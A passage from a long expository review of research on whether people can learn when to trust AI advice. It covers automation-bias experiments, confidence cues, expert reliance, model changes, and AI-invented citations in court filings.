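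People can have a steady response bias without using the aid well. On the setting with few false alarms, alarms were right 87% of the time and silence was right 80% of the time. On the other setting, the figures were 79% and 88%. A well-informed user should therefore have given alarms less weight and silence more weight on the second setting. A single figure for response bias cannot show whether anyone did. The instructions may have made this adjustment harder. They gave 24% and 12% as the shares of all trials with a false alarm, but these were shares of the images without a mine, so the true figures were half as high.

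The aid was also of little use to these participants. With practice, they were right on 84% of images without it and on 81% or 82% with it. Even a perfect understanding of its errors might not have improved their scores much.

### A traffic light for each case

An alternative to teaching people a pattern is to flag doubtful answers as they appear. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues asked 72 doctors with training in language models to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors, as in the group's earlier trial.

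Half of the doctors saw two extra cues whenever they opened a recommendation. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating for that recommendation. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produced a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

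Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It's unclear which cue helped, because every doctor saw either both or neither. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one shown only the accuracy figure and one shown only the light. The light seems more likely to be the cause, since a fixed figure gives no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another, and similar figures barely affected the judgements of age. But the figure may have helped doctors interpret the colours, or prompted them to look at each case more closely.

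The trial tested support given while the doctors were using the AI, and they may not have learned anything from it. Someone can obey a red light without knowing what is wrong with the advice, and Qazi and colleagues did not test the doctors again without the cues. Li and Steyvers' participants, by contrast, could have applied what they learned to new answers from the same AI.

The light also depends on other models detecting the error. They may detect an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one that language models commonly make. If all three models make the same mistake, the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor who relied on the light might check less than she would without it.

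### Which error patterns can people learn?

A pattern is useful only if people can recognise it before they know the answer. The card in the traffic-light experiment listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none. But the task was to decide whether a picture contained a traffic light, so anyone who could count them already knew the answer. The card also listed an accuracy of 83% for pictures without cars, which is easier to use because people can often see whether there are cars. People can usually tell what a question is about too, although the confusion over moral scenarios shows that they can still put a question in the wrong category.

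The pattern must also be simple enough to describe and remember. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in experiments that people's understanding of an AI depends on how simple and how random its error pattern is, and on how many features each case has. An odd rule can still be useful if it is exact. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had made an AI fail under specific conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and there was an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood the rule could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI.

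Language models rarely fail in such a neat pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that small changes in a question's wording, length or format can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A rule about which subjects to doubt won't help a user choose between two versions of a question that look equally safe to her. Anthis and colleagues varied whether an AI failed on easy or hard diagrams, but left to future work the question of whether people can easily learn such uneven patterns.

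Even a clear pattern may not be worth teaching. To judge this, Stringham and colleagues propose two measures. *Coverage* is the share of all the AI's errors that fall within the pattern, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers within it divided by the number of right ones. They chose a minimum error ratio of 0.5, at which one in three answers within the pattern is wrong.

Suppose again that an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right, and that a pattern fits 30 of them, of which it gets 20 right and 10 wrong. Coverage is 50% and the error ratio is 0.5. A user who rejects every answer that fits the pattern will reject half of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones, which gives a d' of about 0.7. But if she solves only half of those 30 questions herself, she gets 15 right where the AI would have got 20, and her score falls from 80 to 75. Avoiding the AI on these questions pays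 only if her own accuracy on them is higher than

1 / (1 + error ratio)

which is 67% here. Below that, she can still benefit from the lesson if it leads her to look the answer up or ask someone who knows.

Finally, the AI's pattern of errors must stay the same after people learn it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that an AI is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall but makes new errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for them.

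The researchers tested this with a game. Players sorted objects with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time and always failed on one kind of object, such as blue squares. Accepting a right answer earned four cents and accepting a wrong one cost sixteen, so players could profit only by learning where the AI failed. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got a version that was right 85% of the time. These players did better if the new version's errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. If it made new kinds of errors, they did worse than players who kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn the pattern again.

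Language models also differ in where they fail. On the same set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 met their threshold for a failure pattern, accounting for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, accounting for 11%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89%.

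## Are experts and experienced AI users better calibrated?

A lesson about one model's weak spots may be out of date as soon as a new model arrives. Teachers who have marked thousands of exercises, computer scientists who know how models fail, and people who use chatbots all day might have more durable skills. Researchers have compared such groups with other people, but the results don't support a general rule that experience helps, or that a little knowledge is worse than none. Most of the comparisons also didn't measure discrimination.

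Even a clear difference in calibration between experienced and inexperienced users would not prove that experience caused it, because nobody assigned people to those groups at random. People who use AI a lot may have started because they already trusted it, and people who got poor results early may have stopped. Those who know a lot about AI may also be better at reasoning in general. A lawyer who uses chatbots every day may spot an invented case because of her knowledge of case law rather than her experience with chatbots.

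"Experience" can mean expertise in the subject, knowledge of AI, or hours of use, and one person may have only one of these. A cardiologist may never have used a chatbot, a programmer may know how language models work but nothing about cardiology, and a student who uses ChatGPT every evening may know little about either subject. Subject experts can check an answer themselves. People who understand AI might know what mistakes to expect, and frequent users can learn from past answers if they find out which ones were wrong.

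### Expertise in the subject

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, for which the fair mark was 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague, and the other half that it came from an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark.

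When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points away from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22% (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the proposed mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

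A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. So on average, teachers removed only about half of the error in the harsh mark and a little over a third of the error in the generous one, although the list showed what the mark should be. Some may have under-corrected on purpose. Teachers commented that grading should allow for illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, and someone who thinks this way may not want to give any student 2 out of 10.

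The experiment shows that experts can treat an AI's mistake differently from a colleague's. It doesn't show whether experts do better than non-experts, since all participants were teachers. It also can't measure how well the teachers distinguish correct marks from incorrect ones, because the proposed mark was always wrong.

The AI label made a clear difference among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those who rated their literacy lower, the difference was small and not significant. The effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". The paper's conclusion is more cautious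 because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

The subgroup figures also measure only the difference between teachers who saw the AI label and those who saw the human one, not how well teachers caught errors. A group that left every bad mark alone, whoever had proposed it, would show no difference. Younger teachers could have been the most accurate overall and still have shown the largest effect of the label.

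*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, 47 trained tutors, with 48 people recruited online. After a short lesson on effective praise, participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of talent. They judged some sets of 20 cases alone and others with GPT-4's verdicts, which were right 16 times out of 20.

| | Tutors | Online participants |
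|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| d' from the group averages | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c from the group averages | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts but also rejected more right ones. They were no better at discriminating between the two, so they seem only to have been more suspicious. Because most of the verdicts were right, the tutors scored slightly lower. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 also gave reasons, highlighted parts of the text, or did both. The two groups' discrimination (d') never differed by more than 0.05. However, each set of cases contained only four wrong verdicts, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 in any one of these conditions.

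The word "followed" also overstates the AI's influence. Working alone, tutors made the same mistake as GPT-4 in 52% of the cases it got wrong, and online participants did so in 54%. Seeing the wrong verdict therefore raised the rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online participants.

However, this probably wasn't a test of expertise, because the tutors were no better than the online participants at judging praise on their own. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), and age might affect how people respond to AI advice. A better test would use experts who clearly outperform other people at the task.

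Professional radiologists are more obviously experts, and they can doubt AI too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. If the same feature of an image can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, by contrast, doubted the AI too little when its recommendations contained planted errors.

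Expertise may also help little when people have to learn from an AI's record. DHInsights reports experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors seemed no better than lay people at identifying an AI's errors in classifying patients. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without a treatment as with it, and the doctors did not notice. The lay people had taken part in an earlier study, so the two groups weren't compared directly. But medical knowledge may not help people much to notice that two recovery rates are the same.

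### Is a little knowledge of AI worse than none?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it appropriately. They compared this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

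They tested the idea on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. Familiarity with AI meant having heard or read about it. Knowledge meant their score on two quiz questions, and experience meant having programmed or used applications that they recognised as AI. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed their answer after AI advice.

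| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rates rise and fall as predicted, but they include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. People with a middling level of knowledge may have accepted more good advice as well as more bad advice. The curve therefore shows how readily people followed AI, but it doesn't show that the most knowledgeable people relied on it appropriately. The 16% rate at the highest level of knowledge is also uncertain, because only 25 people got full marks on the knowledge quiz.

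Horowitz and Kahn report one result that comes closer to measuring discrimination. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of answer changes after AI advice that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. That looks more like a steady gain than a dip. But the share also depends on how often people were wrong to begin with, since someone who starts with the right answer can only change it for the worse.

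*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, where all cadets learn about working with AI. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of these rounds, and the comparison group in 45.1%.

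These percentages can't be used to calculate d' or to tell whether cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept a correction they needed. The cadets' percentage was lower for overreliance and no higher for underreliance, as better discrimination would produce, but both are shares of all the rounds analysed, not of the rounds with wrong or right advice. The number of rounds (516 for cadets and 1,592 for the public) is also about what we would expect if the researchers included every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If half of that advice was right, both groups "failed to follow" right advice about 90% of the time, but many of those people probably had the right answer already.

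The difference in following wrong advice is easier to interpret. In an analysis of wrong advice only, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this, but say their data can't prove it.

Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who recognises the aircraft can reject wrong advice without knowing anything about AI. Adjusting for practice scores should have removed some of this advantage, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets earned a small course bonus for completing the survey.

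The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but in the adjusted analysis, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that knowledge of AI explains the difference between the two groups, although the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a peak among people with a moderate background in AI.

Cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. For comparable members of the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right.

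### Do people who know about AI judge themselves better?

In the first study in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on each one. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more (r = 0.21). In a second study, the researchers offered 245 people money for accurate estimates, and the correlation was almost the same (r = 0.20).

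People who overestimate their total score may still notice which answers are wrong. Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.62 in both studies (0.5 is chance). This roughly measures how well people could tell ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, because 59% of the participants in the first study described relying heavily on ChatGPT without questioning it.

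In the first study, AUROC was unrelated to AI literacy. In the second, it was somewhat lower among people who reported more technical understanding (r = −0.21). This correlation is the only direct evidence in these studies that knowledge of AI might be associated with worse discrimination, and it accounts for about 4% of the variation in AUROC between people.

The main difficulty is that participants rated their own AI literacy. People who generally think highly of their abilities will tend to overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores, which could produce the correlation between literacy and overestimation even if AI knowledge had no effect. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same correlation appears among people who solve the problems without AI. The second study included 207 such people, but the researchers did not give them the literacy questionnaire.

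The people without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, and those with it by 3.8. This also casts doubt on another explanation, from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which argues that AI makes it harder for people to judge themselves because a novice can now produce work that looks like an expert's.

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. Testing this idea would require an objective measure of what people know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures. Self-ratings can also miss changes in behaviour. Clerc and colleagues report that the French workshop led pupils to question a chatbot more often but barely changed their self-ratings.

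### Hours of use

There is even less evidence on whether people who use AI more are better calibrated. Horowitz and Kahn asked whether people had used certain applications, not how often. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links heavy or unreflective AI use to poorer self-monitoring and less accurate confidence. Both concern how people judge their own thinking, which may not predict how well they catch an AI's mistakes. The link could also arise because people who monitor themselves poorly are more inclined to let AI do their thinking.

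Some heavy users are very good at recognising AI-written text, but that doesn't mean they can tell whether the text is true. Hours of use may also be a poor measure of what someone has had the chance to learn. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code often discovers within seconds that it doesn't work, while someone who asks about medieval history may never find out that a date was wrong.

A further experiment with teachers could help separate these kinds of experience. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a plan to measure how often teachers accept good and bad AI advice, and whether this varies with their teaching experience and previous use of AI. Unlike the earlier experiment with Greek teachers, this one would measure how well teachers tell good advice from bad. But the teachers would have chosen how much to use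 AI, so any difference between frequent and infrequent users might not be caused by that use.

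## Do the gains last, and do they survive outside the experiment?

People can use a chatbot for years and learn little about its errors if they rarely find out which answers were wrong. The training that worked best in experiments took place under conditions that made learning much easier. Li and Steyvers' participants, who learned what an AI's confidence figures meant, saw errors in about half the answers and found out immediately. The Berlin students could test a diagnosis with a few clicks. The system also stayed the same throughout. At work, errors may be rare and go unreported, checking an answer may take longer than the answer is worth, and the developer may replace the model next month.

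### Few errors to learn from

Suppose an AI gets one answer in 50 wrong and its errors fall at random. A user who checks 50 answers has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of finding no errors. If she checks only five, the chance is 90%. To be 95% sure of finding at least one error, she would have to check 149 answers.

A few successful checks are weak evidence that an AI is reliable. An AI that is wrong one time in five would still pass five checks 33% of the time, so passing them hardly distinguishes it from one that is wrong one time in 50. Fifty checks would be enough to tell the two apart, because the worse AI would almost never pass them all.

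Learning which answers to doubt takes more errors than learning that errors occur. Li and Steyvers' participants saw about 25 errors each. If a chatbot gets one answer in 50 wrong, a user would have to check 1,250 answers to find 25 errors. If she asks 20 questions a day and checks one answer in ten, that will take her 625 days, and by then she will probably be using a different model. She might need fewer than 25 errors, but the cues in a chatbot's answers are also much weaker than the confidence figure in that experiment.

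Real errors may not occur at random either. If most of them concern one subject, someone who never asks about it may see none for a year, then see several in a week when her work changes. Any alarm she feels after an error also has time to fade, because on average 49 correct answers separate one error from the next, more than twice the number that restored trust in the Berlin aid.

Checking is also less worthwhile when errors are rare. If each check takes two minutes and one in 50 finds an error, a user needs 100 minutes to find each error. That time is well spent on drug doses but not on restaurant tips. So a person who stops checking after a course may still remember what she learned but have decided, perhaps correctly, that the answers she gets don't justify the effort.

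### Errors that nobody notices

These figures assume that the user recognises an error whenever she checks. If she doesn't check, and nothing goes wrong, she will probably assume the answer was right. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions and she notices only five of its 20 errors. As far as she knows, she has seen 95 right answers. If she began by expecting 80% of answers to be right, as firmly as if she had already seen ten, her estimate under Bayes' rule rises to 94%. She started with the right figure and reasoned correctly, but her estimate is now too high because she counted the 15 errors she missed as right answers. With more of the same experience, it would move closer to 95%.

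A user who misses an error also learns the wrong lesson about cues such as the AI's stated confidence. In an example from Li and Steyvers' model, a user who discovered a mistake made with 90% confidence lowered her expectation that the next such answer would be right from 89% to 76%. If she had thought the answer was right, she would have raised her expectation to 90% and given the confidence figure slightly more weight in future.

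People also notice errors mostly in subjects they know. A nurse may catch a chatbot's mistakes about drug doses but miss its mistakes about tax. If it is equally unreliable on both, she will learn to doubt it about medicine, where she could have caught the errors anyway, and to trust it about tax. Similarly, if she checks only the answers that look suspicious, she will never discover the errors in those that look fine. She could avoid this by checking some answers at random, but if only one in 50 were wrong, she would probably have to check many to find an error.

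### Two days later, four weeks later

Most of the experiments on warnings, tutorials and onboarding tested people within minutes of the training. The French school workshop is an exception, but its delay was only two days. A test in a single session cannot show how quickly an effect fades, so employers can't use it to decide how often staff need a refresher.

It is also uncertain whether people apply what they learn to other tasks. The French pupils carried their questioning over to a new subject, but the Berlin students did not extend their doubts about missed alarms to diagnoses. Stringham and colleagues' participants seem to have wrongly applied a lesson about sociology to moral scenarios. Perhaps a procedure, such as asking a follow-up question, carries over more easily than a fact about where one system fails, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to test this.

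One experiment did follow people for four weeks, although it measured a different skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 American and British adults to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, judged them again after discussing them with a chatbot, and then judged some new items alone. The chatbot used GPT-4o and a web search, and tried to persuade them of the right answer.

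Participants were 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than just before using it. But when they judged new items alone after talking to the chatbot, they did 15.3 points worse in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of this decline came from the fake items. Participants seem to have become worse at telling real news from fake, at least immediately after using the AI. If they had only become more inclined to believe the news, they should also have got better at recognising real items, and they did not.

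It is less clear that they permanently lost a skill. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the AI or tiredness explains at least part of the steeper decline. The study had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI, so people may also have grown bored with it.

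The experiment gave people practically no AI errors to catch, so it doesn't show that they became less vigilant towards them. The researchers had selected 55 news items, then removed the six that their system misjudged. Following the chatbot was therefore the best policy, and people whose first answer was wrong changed it in 81% of conversations. The same readiness might have led people to abandon some right answers if the six items had stayed in, but nobody measured this.

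The decline still matters indirectly, because a user who judges less well alone has less to compare an AI's answer with and gains less from rejecting a wrong one. She may also not notice the decline. Eighteen of the 67 participants began sceptical of the chatbot and grew more confident in it, and some said it had taught them to spot false information, but the group as a whole did not improve when working alone.

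How the AI helps may make a difference. People tended to do better on fake items afterwards when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (r = 0.29). But Rani and colleagues examined 21 kinds of conversational strategy, and this result was only just significant (p = 0.047), so it could easily be chance.

### Planting known errors

Airport screeners face an extreme version of the problem of rare errors, since most will presumably never see a real bomb in a passenger's bag. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags. An employer could similarly plant known errors in an AI's answers and tell users straight away whether they had caught them. If the AI gets one answer in 50 wrong and the employer plants errors in four more of those 50, one answer in ten will be wrong.

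This would supply both the errors and the feedback that ordinary use lacks, but it could also teach the wrong things. If the planted errors differ from the AI's own, people may learn to recognise only the planted ones. They may also conclude that the AI is wrong one time in ten, and so reject more of its right answers. Somebody also has to remove every planted error that a user misses, which makes the method risky in a hospital. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed planting errors to measure reliance, which is easier than training people with them because it can be done in a test where nobody acts on the answers.

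Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, describe threat image projection but did not test whether it keeps screeners alert. They tested how 99 professional screeners coped with a fallible aid. The screeners searched X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs while the aid drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Overall, the aid was right on 91% of images. For some screeners, it sometimes produced "miscues", framing a harmless object when there was a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag.

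The researchers had told all the screeners about miscues and given them 66 practice images with feedback on each. In the test, which had 534 images and no feedback, screeners still missed more knives when the aid produced miscues than when it did not. The aid's frame had probably drawn their attention away from the rest of the bag. A screener can know that a frame may be wrong, and even correctly dismiss it, but still miss the knife.

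The warning and practice may still have helped, but every group received both, so their effect can't be measured. Participants also had little practice with miscues, at most eight before the test, because only eight of the 66 practice images contained a gun or knife.

### When the model changes

Even a habit that lasts may not suit the next model, because models differ in how often they guess when they do not know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can decline to answer. In November 2026, of the questions that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly at its highest effort setting, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the figure was 4% in October.

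A model that guesses a lot may also know a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the test's questions right than GPT-6.2 Astra. To see how guessing affects a user, suppose two models each know the answers to 80 of 100 questions.

| | Guesses 59% of the time | Guesses 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
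| Wrong answers | about 12 | about 1 |
| Refusals | about 8 | about 19 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 13% | 1% |

A user of the second model can reasonably learn that if it answers at all, it is almost certainly right. If she trusts the first model's answers in the same way, she will accept about 12 wrong answers instead of one. Someone who switches from the first model to the second may keep checking answers that are nearly always right. Artificial Analysis changed the test's questions in October, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable, but that change alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 59%.

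General lessons about language models also go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimate that 44% of the effects have largely disappeared, 34% have weakened, 16% persist and 6% have grown stronger. The invention of sources is one of the effects that have largely disappeared. In a 2023 study, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented any.

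A course built on AI failures from 2023 might therefore make people suspicious of things that current models do well. It might also omit problems that have grown, such as praising whatever the user prefers. But not everyone uses the newest models, and some models still invent sources. In UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, points out that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

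### Invented cases in court

Lawyers seem well placed to learn vigilance, because they can catch an invented case by looking it up and can face severe penalties for missing one. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* how a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers over invented cases in 2023. Since then, courts have issued orders on the use of AI and lawyers have attended courses on it, but Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observes that the problem persists.

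Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. He had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) shows that the monthly numbers rose steeply until late 2025. They have since begun to fall. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

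Lawyers were also using AI more, so the rise does not show that warnings failed. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at law firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers filed 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year and 100,000 in the next, the number containing an invented case would triple from 100 to 300 even if the share fell from 1% to 0.3%.

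The recent fall does not show that warnings worked either. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools, which fits Queen and Zou's results. If models invent fewer cases, fewer will reach court, even if lawyers check no more than before.

Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October. By late November the database had gained 150 more. At most 117 of these could date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 came from earlier quarters.

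To measure the effect of warnings, researchers would need to know how many filings involved AI and how many of those contained invented cases that no court mentioned. The database contains neither figure. It also combines lawyers with people representing themselves, who may never have taken a course or read a court's order on AI. Of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill counted, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his 100 confirmed or suspected cases to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. He adds that the figures do not establish which group makes more errors.

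Scientific papers offer a more systematic count. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Unlike the court database, this method finds errors that no editor or judge has complained about. It could also help test whether warnings work, if some journals warned authors about invented references and similar journals did not.

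The lawyers who reoffend are more informative about individuals, because they have had both a warning and direct experience of the error. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation. The court warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his sources, but he then filed another document that cited an invented case.

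In February 2026, the judge ended the case by ruling against his client, and in October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem. The offending lawyer had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. At five minutes each, looking up all 60 cases would have taken five hours. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith, and that he either knew his cases were unsound or had consciously avoided finding out. Another lesson on how language models invent cases would probably not have helped him.

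Courses have not always stopped lawyers from repeating the mistake either. According to Charlotin's summary of a Mississippi case from December 2025, the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, although the attorneys had attended professional training. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes another New York case, in which a plaintiff's filings still contained invented cases eight months after a judge first pointed out signs of AI drafting. The court there also found bad faith.

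These examples show that warnings and experience can fail, but not how often. Lawyers who reoffend attract attention, while those who start checking every citation after a first reprimand do not appear in the database again. To judge the effect of a reprimand, researchers would have to follow everyone who received one and compare their later filings with those of similar lawyers who had not.

The errors in court filings are also changing. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now extend beyond invented material, and Hicks mentions arguments that subtly hurt the client. The Mississippi filing cited one invented case and misrepresented three real ones. A lawyer who has learned to confirm that every case exists would have caught only the invented one, because catching the others required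 reading the decisions.
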